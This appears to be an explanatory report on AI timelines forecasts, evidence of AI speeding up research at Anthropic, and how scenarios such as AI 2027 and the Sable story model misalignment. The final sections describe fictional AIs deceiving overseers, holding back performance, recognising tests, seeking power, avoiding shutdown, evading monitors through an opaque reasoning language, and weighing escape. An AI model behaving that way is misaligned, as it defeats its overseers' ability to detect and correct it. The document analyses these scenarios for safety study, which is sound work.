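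Another critic, Peter Johnson, suggested further changes, and the project paid each critic $500. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median forecast, made by extending the time horizon, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal's broader complaint was that nobody should make life decisions on the basis of a model with so little behind it. Lifland answers that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who starts law school is betting that AI will leave time for a legal career, whether or not they put a number on it. He is right that refusing to forecast doesn't remove the bet. It doesn't follow that this model deserved much weight in placing it, when repairs to the code and the assumptions could move the median by more than two years.

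### The December 2025 model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both of the earlier methods. It still uses METR's time horizons to set how capable an AI must be to automate coding, but the horizons now grow with "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Progress can therefore slow down if companies can't keep buying chips and hiring researchers at the present rate, and speed up as AI takes over some of the research.

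The new model put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the old method of extending horizons gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings shortened and in September 2028 if they did not. The new model gave December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the larger of the two differences roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
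| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates for other settings, mostly the growth of horizons | 1 year |

Only part of the last item, about seven months, came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. They say that improving the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. They deserve credit for improving it, but the size of the effect suggests that the next round of improvements could also move the date considerably.

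The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model put the Automated Coder in 2029 if doubling times shortened and in 2034 if they stayed constant. If they stayed constant at the faster recent pace of about four months, the date was 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing the curve's shape alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

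Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the question, so he built a model without them. It has 8 settings, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He assumed that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research and development in January 2026, and that this share would approach 100% without ever reaching it. His median date for 99% was 2032. This is close to the AI Futures Project's date, which shows that the forecast does not depend entirely on time horizons. His result does not independently confirm that date, since he based his model on theirs and took many of his settings from other forecasts. He also spent only about 15 hours on the model.

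### Why longer horizons have become hard to measure

METR finds an AI's time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to its success rates, which fall as tasks get longer, and reading off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well only if the AI fails enough of the tasks.

By 2026, METR was running out of such tasks for the best systems. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, was working at METR when he interviewed Lifland. He said that the latest 50% horizon was about 14 hours and that the task set was close to saturated. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is longer than any task METR has tested, and a few results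 can change the estimate a lot.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because METR has to pay for months of skilled work to time people on a month-long task. The cost rises with each doubling of task length. In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027.

The existing measurements have other weaknesses. Some of the human times are estimates. As far as Kokotajlo knew, METR had used more skilled people for the longer tasks, so the times for short and long tasks are not quite comparable. METR also counts only the times of people who succeed. Filan gave the example of a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour, which would count as a one-hour task. The curve-fitting can also lower an AI's horizon when the AI improves on some tasks. Kokotajlo guessed that the flaws he knew of made little difference in practice.

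Saturation is a more serious problem because it hides whether doubling times are constant or shortening. In the illustration above, the two horizons reach 128 and about 170 hours after a year, both far beyond what METR can measure reliably. After two years they differ by a factor of more than six, but by then the faster one has passed the point at which coding counts as automated. Kokotajlo feared that nobody would be able to tell whether horizons were shooting upwards or growing steadily.

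### Coding speed-up and revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be. One uses the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, uses how much AI speeds up the software engineers at those companies.

A model with only three settings illustrates how to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were that AI made engineers 2 times as fast, that the extra speed doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to engineers working 20 times as fast. The extra speed is the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is a little over 4 doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

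The threshold matters much less here than it does with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to the 32 implied by the full model would delay the date by only three or four months. The present speed-up matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees' answers averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the date would be spring 2029 for a speed-up of 1.2 and September 2027 for a speed-up of 4.

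The doubling time has similar problems. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually capable model. They also expect employees to exaggerate. A constant exaggeration would affect the level more than the trend, but growing enthusiasm could make the trend look faster than it is. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because he deferred to researchers who thought progress was slower.

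Revenue is easier to measure, but its connection to the automation of coding is less clear. In the December 2025 post, AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this method less weight because every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

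Estimates based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, because a fault in METR's tasks would not affect the revenue-based estimate. But the same three people chose the settings and used the same model for everything else, so a mistake there would affect all three dates.

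Each of them combined the methods and adjusted the result by judgement:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A deliberate slowdown by companies or governments would make them later.

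## How scenarios model AI speeding up AI research

AI systems can help with AI research long before they can do all of it. Their help brings a better system sooner, and that system does more of the work, so its own successor arrives sooner still. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some writers reserve the term for an AI that designs its successor with no human help, but the loop can run while people still do much of the work. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez says that each round leaves less time to check a new model for safety before it starts helping to build the next one.

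Kokotajlo and colleagues express the strength of the loop in *AI 2027* as a progress multiplier:

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's model | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 |

With a multiplier of 50, a week brings about as much progress as a year would without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 to 4 in roughly a year, then from 4 to 50 in six months.

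These figures cover only algorithms, so AI progress as a whole speeds up less. If better algorithms and bigger computers each account for half of progress, a multiplier of 3 for algorithms doubles the total pace.

### Why faster employees do not make progress equally fast

A programmer may truthfully report that AI makes her four times as fast even though her company's models improve at almost the old rate, because much of the gain is lost in the steps between writing code and finishing a model.

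Some of the speedup from AI tools goes to work of little value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI tools made them 3 times as fast, but respondents said that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected value to rise less than speed. For example, someone who uses AI to make ten extra charts saves many hours of drawing, but the charts may be of little use.

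Even useful coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and the other half reading, talking to colleagues and deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and changes nothing else, she finishes a week's work in 55% of the time, which makes her about 1.8 times as productive. A single slow step can also hold back a whole company. For example, if two senior people must approve every experiment, writing experiments faster helps little.

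Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test of how much AI has sped up a whole company's labour. The speedup is fourfold if the company would be just as happy with no AI and technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models passed this test, even though the company's employees gave answers averaging 4 when asked about their productivity.

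In July 2026, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the same quantity from how much code Anthropic produced. Anthropic's contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. The result assumes that each line of code was as good as before and no wordier, which Anthropic doubts. Its *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with his conclusion.

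Computing power limits how much more research the extra labour produces. Researchers test ideas by training models, so ten times as many ideas are of limited use if the chips can test only as many as before. Two simple formulas illustrate how much this could matter. Let L be the amount of labour and C the computing power available for experiments, both starting at 1.

- If research effort is √(L × C), four times the labour doubles research effort. A hundred times the labour multiplies it by 10.
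- If research effort is 2 / (1/L + 1/C), four times the labour raises it only to 1.6. Even unlimited labour can't raise it above 2.

These cases differ in how easily labour can substitute for computing power. Researchers can make up for some lack of computing power by running smaller experiments or choosing them better. People who expect a fast takeoff think reality is close to the √(L × C) case, or that substitution is even easier than that, while people who expect bottlenecks think reality is closer to the other case.

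Research effort may also produce less progress over time, as researchers use up the easy ideas. And some progress comes from larger training runs, which depend on how fast companies can buy chips. For these reasons, the speed-up of overall progress should be the smallest of the speed-up figures people cite, and a change in it is much more significant than the same change in an employee's speed.

### How quickly the loop could compound

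Suppose the multiplier for overall progress is 1.7 today. The table shows how long four years of progress at the old pace would take if the multiplier stayed the same, if it rose by 20% after each year's worth of progress, and if it doubled each time. These are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Progress, in years at the old pace | Constant multiplier | Rises by 20% each time | Doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
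| 1 | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 14 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| 3 | 21 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 28 months | 22 months | 13 months |

In the last column, the four stages take about 7.1, 3.5, 1.8 and 0.9 months. Each takes half as long as the one before, so the total can never exceed about 14 months, no matter how much progress is required. The same arithmetic gives an infinite time horizon on a finite date, and both results are unrealistic if taken literally, because something would run short first.

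All three columns match after seven months. Even a forecaster who knows the multiplier exactly can't tell from it which column describes the real world, because that depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the multiplier.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For most of 2026, the public evidence on the multiplier consisted largely of surveys and companies' statements about themselves. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little information about the level of risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

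Anthropic then let METR look at much better evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, and it came out on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of past gains in algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys, and data on how much code Anthropic's employees and AI agents produced. They also conducted about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

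METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x. The estimate applies to tasks with clear criteria for success. Team members disagreed among themselves, but most accepted the doubling.

The main published evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the index, and Anthropic calculates its own version. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

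Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training these three models between July and October. The writer of the newsletter thezvi finds METR's conclusion convincing but concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The published case for a lasting change therefore depends heavily on three models that outsiders cannot test.

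METR is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez describes two reasons that remain in the public version. First, Anthropic's researchers say that AI has sped up their own areas a lot, and one credits it with promising discoveries made by giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which worked. Second, the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This timing suggests that AI contributed, but a better training method could have both made Claude a better programmer and sped up progress.

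Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. If both figures were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals would have produced no more than a twofold gain in progress.

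METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas, and found no significant bottleneck. It has little confidence in this result because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

#### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. As a result, METR says, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

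Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers with the weaker part of the argument, so METR's independence matters more. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies do give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

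METR says its estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR adds that the estimate may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

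The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals did. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace could double without any change in the pace of the field, and scenarios depend on the pace of the leading company.

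#### The line that Anthropic drew for itself

Anthropic's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress crosses it by going, or being about to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She judged from its redacted public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

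Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez says METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By the time Rodriguez finished her episode, a newer filing stated that it had met the threshold.

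### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, began by separating the part of the speed-up that AI had caused. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, the other causes would have raised the pace to 1.2 by themselves. AI then multiplied that pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. (The match with Anthropic's earlier benchmark figure is a coincidence.)

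Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of a multiplier of at least 1.7 in November 2026 below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three forecasters'. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the new figure puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The update is mainly about the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone that comes after the Automated Coder. This is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated its arrival in several ways, including by extrapolating "research taste", or skill at judging which experiments to run.

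| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI keeps taking over research tasks at Anthropic at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Each extra ECI point adds more to the speed-up than the last, and this trend continues | July or December 2027 |
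| A simple model of the feedback loop by Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a multiplier of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method filters the many futures that the AI Futures Model simulates with different settings. The forecasters kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. AI progress tends to be very fast in these futures. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date became later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than the rise in most of the futures they had first kept.

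After weighing the methods, all the forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually every task, and able to automate all white-collar work, would exist before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

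Lifland and colleagues wrote the post quickly and warn that it may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them start from data about Anthropic and two depend on what its staff report. The elimination method discards most of a model's runs, but if the model gave less than a 4% chance to what then seemed to happen, its structure may be wrong, and discarding runs doesn't fix that. The forecasters looked for an explanation for the mismatch but could not reach strong conclusions.

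The result also depends heavily on treating 1.7 as known. If the 80% share stays the same, METR's range gives a multiplier of about 1.2 if progress has sped up 1.3 times and about 2.1 if it has sped up 3 times. The low end would mean the multiplier has barely changed from the 1.2 that the forecasters had assumed for May.

If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. It resembles the doubling column in the illustration above and depends on the same strong feedback.

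### Objections and replies

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that Anthropic's scores have risen quickly but attributes part of the rise to Claude Mythos's training run, which was much bigger than those of earlier models. Such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, the multiplier would be about 1.3. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had let it publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair to METR, but outsiders can't test it, and the published evidence doesn't rule out Ord's reading.

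METR's result has some independent support. Rodriguez reports that METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models, and nearly always found that the pace had roughly doubled. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked public data expecting to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced by what he found. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, said he had been seriously wrong.

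A doubled pace won't necessarily lead to further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He asks how much METR's findings should change anyone's view of each link.

- **From better AI to more labour.** Modest gains on the capabilities index produced a large increase in useful labour, so he now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before.
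- **From more labour to more research effort.** Extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, such as those of some economists. It does not rule out a shortage that appears later, which he always considered the more plausible kind.
- **From more research effort to better AI.** Some of the recent progress came from research being easier than expected, for instance in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. That suggests that effort buys somewhat more progress than he had thought.

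The harmonic formula, 2 / (1/L + 1/C), shows what Davidson means by a strong bottleneck. With computing power fixed, no amount of labour could raise research effort above 2, and a speed-up of 1.7 would already require a more than fivefold increase in labour. A slightly weaker bottleneck, with a ceiling of 5 or 10, would look almost the same as no ceiling until the multiplier got much higher. METR's search for bottlenecks covered only the next 12 months, and at a higher multiplier those months would contain more progress than METR had ever experienced. Davidson concludes that timelines should get shorter, but he updates only moderately towards an explosive feedback loop, which he considers far from inevitable.

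Other sceptics doubt the benchmarks themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with records of how people at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers' need for tasks that a computer can mark, which tends to exclude the messy parts of a job.

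This is a serious objection to any forecast that translates test scores directly into automated research. It applies less directly to METR's estimate, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released comparably detailed figures. METR limited its claim to well-specified tasks, but the feedback loop depends on AI being useful for real research, which has vague goals and slow results. If AI improves twice as fast at tasks that a computer can mark and only slightly faster at everything else, the multiplier will level off once the easily marked share of research is done.

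Newer evidence has not settled this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models were quickly getting better at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. Rodriguez mentions mathematics as a case where tests may understate progress. AI's scores there have not accelerated much, but AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

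The evidence therefore supports a real speed-up at Anthropic, probably caused largely by AI, with a multiplier that could plausibly be 1.3 or 2. The evidence gives much weaker support to any particular column of the compounding table. A forecast of superintelligence within a year requires both a multiplier near METR's central estimate and strong feedback from then on.

### What takeoff speed does to the warning interval

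A faster takeoff shortens the warning interval between an alarming harm and an irreversible one, while investigations and new laws take as long as before. Suppose the progress made during that interval would have taken four years at the old pace. In the illustration, a constant multiplier of 1.7 shortens the interval to 28 months, and a multiplier that keeps doubling shortens it to 13 months. The interval shrinks less if the alarming abilities arrive before the takeoff, because progress early in the interval is then close to the old pace.

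The time left to respond also depends on when in the interval the incident happens. If it happens when AI has made half of the progress in question, 14 months remain with a constant multiplier, but only about eleven and a half weeks with the doubling multiplier. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR took twelve weeks from starting its work at the company to publishing a report.

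## What scenarios assume about alignment and its detection

In *AI 2027*, the first sign that OpenBrain may be losing control of its AI is a handful of odd internal test results. Nobody has been hurt, and each result could have an innocent explanation. The scenario reaches this point through a chain of assumptions about how training shapes an AI's goals, and its two endings differ mainly in how much people learn about those goals in time.

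### How the agents come by their goals

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain can train a model to follow its specification but cannot write the specification directly into the model. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues give their best guess about what happens inside the model at each stage of training.

The model first learns to predict text from the internet. At this stage it can imitate almost any author, and a suitable prompt will make it write as a helpful assistant would. OpenBrain then trains it to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant all the time. The role becomes fixed, and the model also learns what it is and what situation it is in.

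The problem begins when the company trains the model to carry out long tasks by itself and rewards it for succeeding, because strict honesty sometimes lowers its score. The model can still see itself as honest and score well if its idea of honesty loosens, so that convenient phrasing no longer counts as a lie. It may also come to put helpfulness above honesty and accept a lie if it gets the job done.

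Training can also lead a model to value something it first pursued only as a means. Suppose a model gathers information and computing resources because they help it serve its users. At first it reasons through this connection every time. That reasoning uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training favours versions of the model that skip it. Eventually the model gathers resources for their own sake, although its everyday work may look much the same.

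Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that the successive agents turn out as follows:

| Model | Alignment | Behaviour or aims |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | Mostly aligned | Flatters people somewhat and repeats the company's official line |
| Agent-3 | Misaligned, but not working against the company | Tries to look good to its overseers and is honest only where training can check |
| Agent-4 | Adversarially misaligned | Wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown |
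| Agent-5 | Aligned to Agent-4 instead of the specification | Wants to make the world safe for Agent-4 |

Misalignment becomes adversarial with Agent-4. Agent-3 has the wrong goals but hasn't thought much about them, and apart from its dishonesty, it mostly follows instructions. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and undergoes much more intensive training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. By September 2027, it understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to deceive the company to achieve them.

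Copies of Agent-3 help to grade Agent-4's behaviour during this training, but Agent-4 is more capable and knows what will please them. Agent-3 makes some attempt to align Agent-4, but it fails for much the same reasons that OpenBrain's staff failed to align Agent-3. It can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge are unwilling to give up much performance for safety.

### How likely the writers thought this was

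Lifland recalls that the team gave these particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. That estimate covers only the goals in the story, not misalignment in general. AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, lists several possibilities. An AI might adopt the goals its developers wrote down, the goals they had in mind, or a distorted version of either. It might also care about getting high scores or, as in the story, about things that tended to go along with high scores in training, such as power.

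Several of these outcomes would count as misalignment. If there were five possible kinds of goal, each with a 20% chance, and developers wanted only two of them, the chance of misalignment would be 60%, even though no single kind of misaligned goal was more than 20% likely. Some misaligned goals would be more dangerous than others. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it quite plausible, for instance, that Agent-4 would care about human wellbeing to some extent, though in the story it does not.

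The team had less evidence here than for its other forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the team stood at a whiteboard and asked what the AI was really trying to do at each point in the story. Most of them already expected misalignment when the project began, and he admits that such views are hard to change. He says he is generally confused about how likely alignment is to go well.

He has since tried a simple model in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company uses for alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. He thinks it leaves out the hard part, estimating how likely a given kind of training is to produce a given goal. For timelines, the forecasters could at least argue about how to extend METR's trend. They had no equivalent trend for alignment, so readers have less reason to trust this part of the scenario than its forecasts of computing power or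 coding ability.

### What OpenBrain finds

OpenBrain has trouble interpreting its evidence well before Agent-4 exists. During honesty training in the spring of 2027, Agent-3 fabricates data less and less often, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. They can't check all its work, because it takes people several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one.

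The company relies on indirect tests. For example, it asks Agent-3 the same question twice, wiping its memory in between, to see whether the answers agree. It also stages situations in which the model appears to be unsupervised, and trains misaligned models, called model organisms, to find out whether its safety methods can correct them. The methods fail on the worst of these models, which behave well in training and testing but badly afterwards.

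Agent-4 does well in the staged situations because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it recognises them as tests. Two other findings in September 2027 make the safety researchers suspicious:

- Random disturbances to the model's internal workings improve its performance on some alignment tasks. They would normally make a model worse, so this suggests that it was holding back.
- Probes, which detect patterns of internal activity associated with particular topics, show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either.

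The probes also raise false alarms. Suppose, for example, that Agent-4 thinks about deceiving OpenBrain in 100 out of every 100,000 passages of its reasoning. If the probes catch 90 of these and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless passages, OpenBrain sees about 2,088 flags, compared with 2,000 for a perfectly loyal model. OpenBrain has no loyal Agent-4 to compare with, so it cannot tell that 2,088 is too many.

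The two findings together are more worrying than either alone. If a manager initially thought there was a 10% chance that Agent-4 was working against the company, and each finding was three times as likely if that were true, the two findings would raise the estimate to 50%, provided they were independent. The model organisms don't raise it further, because they show only that OpenBrain could miss a scheming model. But they do mean that Agent-4's good behaviour in other tests is little reason to lower it.

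A 50% chance would be alarming for a system that also runs the company's cybersecurity. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. OpenBrain's leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it very plausible that a real company would not catch such an AI at all, so the safety team is lucky to have even this inconclusive evidence.

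### Whether a public disaster comes first

In *AI 2027*, no public AI disaster happens before the committee votes on Agent-4. The closest events are the theft of Agent-2 by human spies and a test in July 2027. Outside evaluators retrain Agent-3-mini on biological weapons data and find that it gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions. The test shows a risk of misuse, but nobody makes a weapon.

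The alarm that leads to the vote is an internal finding, which the public learns about from a leaked memo. Agent-4's apparent sabotage still counts as a warning shot, and in one ending it helps persuade the committee to slow down.

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but the problem remains. By December 2027, people remember earlier predictions of AI-enabled bioweapons, massive disinformation and stock market crashes. None of these has come true, so they are less inclined to believe new warnings.

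The story has no spectacular escape because Kokotajlo, in particular, thinks a misaligned AI would usually do better to stay where it is. Lifland explained on AXRP that the leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an AI that left would have little computing power and would soon fall behind the AI systems still inside. Someone might also notice its escape, and people would then unite against it. If it stays and appears trustworthy, the company will gradually let it make more decisions, and the government may follow.

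An AI that expects its successor to have different goals has much less to lose by escaping, because it will lose its influence anyway. Lifland considers this the strongest case for an escape. It also suggests that a noisy public failure would be most likely when AI systems are capable enough to act on their own goals but can't yet align the next generation to them.

### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, includes a story about a fictional company, Galvanic, that builds an AI called Sable. Galvanic's developers have even less evidence about whether their AI is aligned. According to a review on Astral Codex Ten, the book presents the story as only one example of how disaster might happen.

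The AI model Sable has different goals from its developer, Galvanic, before any customer uses it. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the difference becomes important while Sable is working on math problems. Sable considers how to get more of what it wants, holds back its most impressive results to avoid attention, and finds a way to make its next round of training preserve its plans. The engineers are pleased with the results the next morning and train the model to do more of the same. A few days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

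In the Sable scenario, only the engineers could have noticed in time, and they had been careful. A passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes about half a dozen safeguards against escape, all of which had worked on earlier models. But as Sable thinks for longer, its thoughts develop into something like a different language, with its own concepts as well as its own words, and the safeguard that should have raised the alarm doesn't trigger.

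Unlike OpenBrain's researchers, who have warning signs they can't interpret, Galvanic's engineers see only good results. Even if they looked for trouble, they would find that the model had done its work and that every safeguard showed normal operation. To suspect a problem, they would have to doubt the safeguards themselves, and the only evidence about how well those work comes from weaker models.

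Sable goes on to kill humanity with an engineered form of cancer. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of the book, calls its argument urgent but not well developed. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on their website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped straight to superintelligence.

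The story shows how every safeguard could fail without anyone noticing, but it isn't evidence that this is likely, because its writers chose that outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think an undetected failure is very plausible, but they wrote a scenario in which there is a warning.

### A scenario in which alignment proves tractable

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, misalignment arises at the same point as in the race ending, because both endings share Agent-4. But many more people could notice it, because OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, making its alignment team about five times as large.

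The researchers cut off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, and question earlier versions of the model separately about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict one another when asked for details. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to understand the internals of AI systems and was hiding this so that it could align its successor to itself. This finally persuades OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

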